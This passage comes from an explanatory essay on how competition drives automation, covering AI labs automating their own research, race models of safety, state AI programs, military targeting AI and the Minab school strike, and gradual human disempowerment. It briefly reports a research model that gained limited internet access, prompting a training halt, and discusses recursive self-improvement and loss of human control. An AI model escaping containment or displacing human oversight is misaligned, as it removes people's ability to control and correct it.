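| **Too little:** firms ignore gains to customers and imitators | No | Customers and imitators | Subsidize adoption or innovation |
| **Too little:** each firm faces high fixed costs | No | Small firms and their customers | Share AI systems across firms |
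| **Too little:** firms wait for others' trials | Needs other firms, but not rivals | Firms that could have learned from a trial | Fund trials and publish the results |

If all the firms in an industry merged, the merged company would still replace the $100 worker with the $95 machine, because each firm's saving is a gain to the firms as a group and the losses fall on workers and taxpayers. For the same reason, rivals would have little interest in agreeing not to buy such machines.

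Ending a race to automate could still help some displaced workers by giving them more time to find new work. Suppose automation would take 16 years to get halfway without competitive pressure, but competition had shortened that to 10. Ending the race would restore the 16 years, which is still six years less than Beraja and Zorzi consider most efficient.

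## AI developers racing to automate their own research

AI that writes code and runs experiments may help a developer build its next model sooner, and that model may help even more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point, but that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

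An AI developer that falls behind may not get a second chance, unlike an IT supplier that can bid again when a contract comes up for renewal, because the rival's lead may also speed up its research. This gives developers a reason to automate research early, even before the savings cover the cost.

### Whether a small lead would grow

Suppose two otherwise identical developers each double their research speed every year by using their own AI, and one is three months behind the other. The follower speeds up in the same way three months later, so it stays three months behind. But after three years the leader makes eight times as much progress in three months as it did at the start, so the same delay leaves the follower with a much weaker model than the leader's. The delay grows only if the follower speeds up less, perhaps because it has fewer chips or because the leader keeps its best models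 for its own researchers.

The speed-up may also fade, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that helps them think faster doesn't supply more of it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes for simplicity that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Research then speeds up only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers who work nine times as fast find improvements three times as fast.

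Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, AI has to make researchers four times faster with each improvement to keep the same pace. A six-month wait for the next improvement shrinks to 4.9 months if AI makes them six times faster, but grows to 6.9 months if it makes them only three times faster. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, takes these obstacles seriously but warns that a naive extrapolation from current trends leads to superintelligence within a year.

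Imitation also makes it harder for a leading developer to extend its lead. When a developer sells its model, rivals can use it for their own research and learn from whatever the developer's products reveal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's and others in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026. METR found that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as before during that period. Faster research evidently didn't give Anthropic a runaway lead, though its rivals may have been speeding up as well.

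### How racing can make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

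In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both teams know these values, and e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.1. The other team can't beat that score even if it takes no precautions. So the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have taken full precautions and still won.

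If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8. The second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4 to win, which would give it an expected value of 0.4. Letting the leader win gives it the same value, half of 0.8, so it has no reason to take the risk. The chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%, although neither team has become more capable.

The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

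| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Top of capability range (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in the second row because each team expects to win less often. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each wins half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point but adds half a point to its risk of causing a disaster, so neither team cuts. With five teams, the same cut adds only a fifth of a point of risk, because the team probably won't win. All five therefore cut their safety to 40%.

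Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close gives up precautions to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge, as in the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little. Knowledge can also lead teams to take fewer risks when it shows that one team is far ahead.

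This race has a single prize, and every team chooses its precautions once. The teams can't catch up, learn how to make the technology safer or wait for someone else to learn how. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Being behind therefore doesn't always make a competitor reckless, and the danger may come when it catches up.

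*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard in a technology race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping to it. When the rewards for being first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

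### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

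The main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

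METR's researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They confidently ruled out growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training as an explanation, but developers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and experimental computing power speeds it up by 100%. Counting the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, a rival with few chips would gain much less from using the same AI.

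Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster its researchers now work. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from the eightfold rise in code that their output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some colleagues disagreed, including Cotra, who put the figure nearer ten because labour is only one of several factors in how fast models improve. She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

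People still direct the work. METR's researchers understood that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might do so soon, and METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The speed-up may be smaller on messy tasks that neither a program nor a language model can easily grade.

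Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry therefore limits what the public can check. Such secrecy may make a race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they add that it also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was going, but not whether competition was the reason, and Anthropic would want faster research even without competitors. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus for investors as saying explicitly that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company selling shares has reasons to present an expensive plan as unavoidable, but it also faces legal trouble if it misleads investors about its risks.

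### What happened when Anthropic reached its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company meets it when it observes or expects two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

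In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of two, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, but reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, so being 0.03 below the threshold means little. Because Anthropic's promise depends on this number, it leaves a lot to the company's own judgement.

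Anthropic may also recognize a significant acceleration too late. On November 2 it added to its prospectus that it had previously identified one only after it happened. Allowing the company to act on expectations should help with this delay, but outsiders can't see the forecasts behind its decision.

Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for insider threats and testing its models more thoroughly. It can do these things without its competitors. Its policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

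### Whether one developer can slow down alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own. According to Fortune (2026), by June it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown while METR's researchers were finding that Anthropic had sped up.

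These positions are consistent if Anthropic would stop once its rivals did. Developers would then need only proof that the others had stopped, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agreement would also need penalties for cheating. Public statements can't show which situation the developers are in, because a company that planned to cheat would also say it favoured a joint pause.

On November 18, critics issued a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organized the statement and that the organizers also objected to the February decision. In its earlier statements, Anthropic defended continuing by arguing that a pause has to include its competitors. The critics are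 right that conditional support for a pause doesn't reduce the risk from what Anthropic builds in the meantime, but that is a separate question from whether stopping alone would reduce the overall danger.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of slowing down depends on which team does it. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, suppose the second team falls back to 0.7. The leader can then double its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If the leader falls back to 1.2 instead, its lead and its safety both shrink to 0.1. A developer in second place could therefore make the race safer by slowing down, while a leader might do better to keep its lead and use it to take precautions. But the model assumes that all teams are equally careful for a given lead. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can justify staying in the race from any position, and outsiders have trouble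 testing that belief.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop briefly without waiting for others. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

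OpenAI had its own reasons to fix that problem, because a model that escapes and damages other companies' systems would also expose its developer to lawsuits and investigations. A halt is harder to justify to shareholders when most of the benefit goes to other people. A halt also gives up more progress the longer it lasts and the faster research is moving. If research moves twice as fast as before, a 12-day halt gives up as much progress as a 24-day halt would have at the old pace.

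Anthropic could have afforded a similar break. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Unlike the firm in the earlier example, it didn't have to automate or close. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. A company can leave its chips idle for two weeks far more easily than for a year, and the longer it holds back, the more it needs its rivals to do the same.

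## Rivalry between states in the economy and in war

When a state strengthens its defences, its neighbours often can't tell whether it means to protect itself or to attack them. They arm in response, and the first state may end up less safe. John Herz, a scholar of international relations, named this the security dilemma in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence.

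Weapons that differ only in their software are hard to tell apart. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that needs its pilot's approval to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight.

Suppose two states each decide whether to let their drones choose targets. If both keep people in charge, each gets an outcome worth 10. If both let the machines choose, each gets 6, because the machines may start a fight that neither state wanted. If only one does, it gets 9 and the other gets 0.

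Each state does best if both hold back, which is worth 10 to it, while handing over when the rival holds back is worth 9. But if p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and handing over is worth 9p + 6(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. Two states that are each 80% sure the other will hold back would therefore both hand the choice to machines, even though both would be better off if neither did.

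If better defences raised the expected payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 4, a state would need to be only 67% sure that its rival would hold back too, and the same two states would keep people in charge. Inspections could also help by raising p, but not if handing over alone were worth 11, because the example would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Where rivalry is ordinary trade

Most economic uses of AI don't threaten other countries. If Chinese factories use AI to make cheaper solar panels, German households save money. China is no less safe when German hospitals use AI to read scans faster.

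Governments can still harm each other by competing for exports. Suppose the two firms in the Cournot example, before either automated, are in different countries and sell everything to a third country. Each earns $4 million a year. If one government pays its firm a subsidy of $1 a unit, its country earns $4.44 million after the cost of the subsidy, and the other country's firm earns only $2.78 million. The other government then does better by paying the same subsidy, which leaves each country with $3.11 million.

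This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between governments. James Brander and Barbara Spencer analyzed such contests in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985). The two countries lose $1.78 million between them, but their customers gain $2.89 million from lower prices. A contest to subsidize AI in export industries could therefore hurt the competing governments but benefit the world as a whole, which is rarely true of an arms race.

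Trade and security overlap. A factory that uses AI to build cheap camera drones can also build military ones, so a neighbouring country may reasonably worry about automation that the owners adopted only to cut costs. A country that rents all its AI from abroad may worry that the supplier's government will cut it off during a dispute.

### What governments give as their reasons

China, the United States and the European Union all have programs to spread AI through their economies. On August 26, 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its "AI Plus" guideline, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the guideline targets more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than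 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

These targets are a poor measure of automation. A phone with an AI assistant would presumably count towards the 70% even if its owner still did all the same tasks. The guideline also directs officials to assess the risk to employment and to favour innovation that creates jobs, much like the steering that Korinek and Stiglitz propose.

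China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) reports that the official reason for AI Plus is to develop "new quality productive forces", meaning growth that comes from better technology instead of more labour and investment. Rivalry with other countries is more visible in a follow-up plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET. Its aims include a "globally leading" system of open-source AI and 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others.

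In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in AI and says that whoever has the largest AI industry will gain economic and military benefits. The plan names slow adoption by large, established organizations as a major obstacle. It also calls for defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI in their security services. President Trump again described a race in two later orders, one in November 2025 on using AI for scientific research and one in December against state AI laws.

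The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, from October 2025, encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI first when solving a problem. The Commission wants to make European industry more competitive and achieve "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The strategy presents other countries mainly as competitors that are ahead and suppliers that Europe relies on too much.

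| Program | Main reason given | Dated target for adoption | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus | Growth through better technology | Over 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Small, though the manufacturing plan aims for global leadership |
| US AI Action Plan | Global dominance in AI | None for the economy as a whole | Central |
| EU Apply AI Strategy | Competitiveness and technological sovereignty | None of its own; an older EU goal is for 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030 | Competitors and suppliers |

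The reasons a government gives are weak evidence of why it acts, just as they are when executives blame their competitors. American officials may mention China because doing so helps them win money and votes. Chinese officials may think about the United States more than they write about it. China would also have good reason to automate even if it had no rivals, because its workforce is shrinking.

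Rivalry is an especially poor explanation for automation inside government offices. If the French tax authority answers letters with AI, the German one loses no taxpayers and is under no pressure to do the same. Tight budgets and a wish for faster service are likelier reasons. (Whether citizens lose influence over a state that needs fewer of them is a separate question.)

### How the war in Ukraine moves decisions to machines

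War gives rivals a more direct way to force automation on each other. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out both signals during the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs them most. Ukrainian and Russian forces can avoid this by connecting drone and pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

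They can also use software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the final stretch by itself. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit that needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate would need fewer than two at 75%.

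Automating the steering is a response to competitive pressure in the strict sense, because the pilot could steer if the enemy weren't jamming the signal. The pilot still picks the target, and the machine takes over only the steering.

Jamming can also cut the connection before the pilot has found anything to attack. A drone that can't search for targets alone then has to turn back or crash, which gives an army a reason to automate the search as well. Time pressure is another reason to automate. If two drones approach each other at a combined 500 km/h, they cover the last kilometre in about seven seconds, too little time for a pilot to study a blurred picture and discuss it with an officer.

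The number of drones each person supervises also matters. Suppose one person supervises 50 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. Working without breaks, that person has 12 seconds for each decision. An army short of soldiers may accept this, but someone who approves a strike every 12 seconds is mostly trusting the software. The next step is to let the person choose only an area and a type of target, such as tanks, and leave the individual attacks to the drones.

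Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times has so far left the final decision to strike to people, because the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a developer at the drone maker Aero Center explained that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon figures from 2024, AI recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a lot since then, so poor accuracy may not restrain armies for long.

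### Maven in the Iran war

The United States relied heavily on AI to choose targets in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the system recommends aircraft or missiles to strike them. An officer can then order the strike from the same screen.

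*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as they could have struck without it. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

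A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a careful review takes an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 42 teams working around the clock. A staff of 2,000 could supply those teams, but not a staff of 20. Planners can review fixed targets such as bases before a war starts, so the time pressure should be worst for targets that move.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, defended the use of AI as a way to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That argument is sound for a missile launcher that will have moved in twenty minutes, but weak for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, because a day's delay would usually make little difference.

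More strikes didn't bring victory either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Cooper told the White House by July that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. If he is right, armies may be competing for a smaller advantage than they think.

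### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by November 26, though investigators had submitted theirs to the regional command in April, Egypt Independent reported.

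The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Former officers told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound was probably on a target list that US forces had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Because the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, Albergotti concluded that the strike was a human mistake, which AI probably would not have made.

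Later reporting gave AI a larger part. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes that investigation. Its headline overstates the findings, since the officials also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team for the Middle East had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

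Staff also used Maven to cut the time for checks from hours to minutes, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is also disputed. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to produce and rank lists of targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that US forces used Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists.

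These accounts are mostly compatible. People entered the false information and failed to correct it, and faster software then let others act on it with less checking. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike, and he is probably right. But a person who has a minute to approve a target may add little to what the software recommends.

Rivalry explains only part of what went wrong. The United States chose when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day, and Iran had no comparable system that forced the Americans to hurry. Nothing Iran did required the Pentagon to cut a safety team from ten people to one. American officers might answer that they have to practise fighting at this speed because they would need it in a war with China, but they could practise in exercises, where a mistake doesn't kill anyone.

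The military responded to the strike by using more AI. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks of its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir added a feature that looks for signs that a target is invalid. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some experts also want software to compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps. Such checks could have saved the children in Minab. They augment analysts' work if analysts have time to investigate the extra warnings, but they could also become an excuse to employ even fewer analysts.

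Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. Competitive pressure may contribute to this. Commanders can see at once if they strike fewer targets than they could have, but they may not learn for months, if ever, that they chose the wrong building.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

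In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the US armed forces. In his memo, he described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI. He called for forces to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth's judgement about risk could be right for one army and still be dangerous if every army acts on it. A US commander with slower AI might lose a battle, but if Chinese commanders reason the same way, both sides end up with unreliable weapons and neither gains an advantage.

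The contract language led to a public dispute with Anthropic. According to CSIS, the company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that restricted their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars military suppliers from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

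Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for them. The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to fight, within the law, without having to ask a supplier for permission. The law leaves the government a lot of room. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

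In August a federal court in California found that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version issued under another law, accepting that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

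The dispute shows how competition between suppliers can weaken a limit that one of them sets. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide AI on classified networks. Anthropic still had some leverage, because connecting a new model to those networks takes a lot of work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained that he couldn't simply switch on a replacement. He promised that the Pentagon would never again rely on a single model, which would make the next supplier that refuses easier to replace.

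### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think American officials misunderstand China's aims. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence doesn't show China racing the United States to superintelligence. AI Plus fits that view, because its targets are for using AI in factories, shops and offices. A country can reach 90% adoption by 2030 even if another country gets there first.

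Talk of a race may also start one. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could lead governments to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing yet. In the example of the two states with drones, both hold back if each is 90% sure that the other will. If speeches about winning reduce that confidence to 80%, both hand over the decision, which confirms each state's fears about the other.

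A precedent dates from the 1960 presidential campaign, when John F. Kennedy accused the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet force also grew enormously during the 1960s, though the Soviets had other reasons to expand it.

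But China's own documents contain similar language. Its 2017 national plan for AI called the technology a new focus of international competition and set a goal of leading the world by 2030. Its armed forces write openly about preparing for "intelligentized" warfare. American planners also can't base their defences on what Chinese leaders intend today, because intentions can change faster than a country can build an army.

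These points justify watching China's military closely and preparing for a rival with good autonomous weapons. They give much weaker support to the idea that the first country to reach some level of AI wins everything. Chinese officials who hear Americans make this claim have to plan for the possibility that Americans believe it, which gives them a reason to hurry that they may not have had before.

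### Limits that rivals have accepted

Rivals can agree on limits even when they distrust each other. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't legally binding and includes no inspections.

It was also a fairly easy promise to make. Long-range missiles take up to half an hour to arrive, and submarines can retaliate even after a successful first strike, so neither country gains much by letting a machine decide in seconds. Both have a lot to lose from a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false. Keeping a person in charge is a far greater disadvantage for a drone trying to shoot down another drone.

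States have also banned a weapon before any army used it widely. A 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Armies had little need for such lasers because they had other ways to stop soldiers. But many armies badly want autonomous drones, and a ban on them would be harder to verify because the forbidden part would be software.

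At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but China and the United States did not. Reuters quoted the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead. If he meant the term strictly, each government would do better by going ahead whatever the others did, so inspections alone wouldn't be enough to make governments comply with a treaty.

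UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. Halfway through the conference, 98 countries supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A few days after the conference ended, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on behalf of the Red Cross that no technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

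The 98 countries could sign their own treaty on autonomous weapons, as other groups of states did on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some companies and smaller armies from building them, but it would do little to reassure a country at war with one of the large powers.

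## Whether pressure in one field carries over to the others

Government offices face little direct pressure from foreign rivals, but competition among companies and armies could still affect courts, schools and elections by changing who has money and whom governments need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this would happen, and that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling.

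### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people.
3. Rivalry rewards companies and governments that replace people with AI, and replacing people weakens both kinds of influence.
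4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Power in one field buys power in the others, so the trouble spreads.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

Most of this argument rests on the claim that institutions treat people well because they need people's work. Most people in rich countries have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their labour. Governments tax wages and rely on soldiers and police officers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

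The evidence for this is suggestive. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live largely off income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work, because pensioners vote. But their governments still need the work of the pensioners' children, so neither case is a clean test.

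People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they direct 90% of spending, and then the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 18%. They would spend twice as much as before, but AI systems would direct the other 82% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because automated companies bid up the price of land and energy. If those prices tripled while people's income doubled, people could afford a third less of both.

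### Four reasons to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why AI would come to dominate the economy. One is competitive pressure, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI decide. The other three would also influence a company with no rivals. One of these is that AI is easier to scale up than a workforce, since a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Another is that gaps in regulation favour AI, because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply only to people.

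The remaining reason is that people and companies stop investing in human skills. Suppose training as a translator costs $60,000 and raises a person's pay by $10,000 a year. The training pays off over a thirty-year career, but not for somebody who expects AI to take over the work in five years. If enough students decide against training, translators become scarce and expensive, and employers who would have kept hiring them turn to AI sooner.

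Besides facing rivalry and tight budgets, governments may prefer AI to officials who take bribes or challenge orders. Rivalry matters less in culture. People talk to AI companions because they are patient and always available, and would do so even if every company and government stopped competing. Ending the competition would therefore slow the shift from people to AI but not stop it.

### How one field can weaken the others

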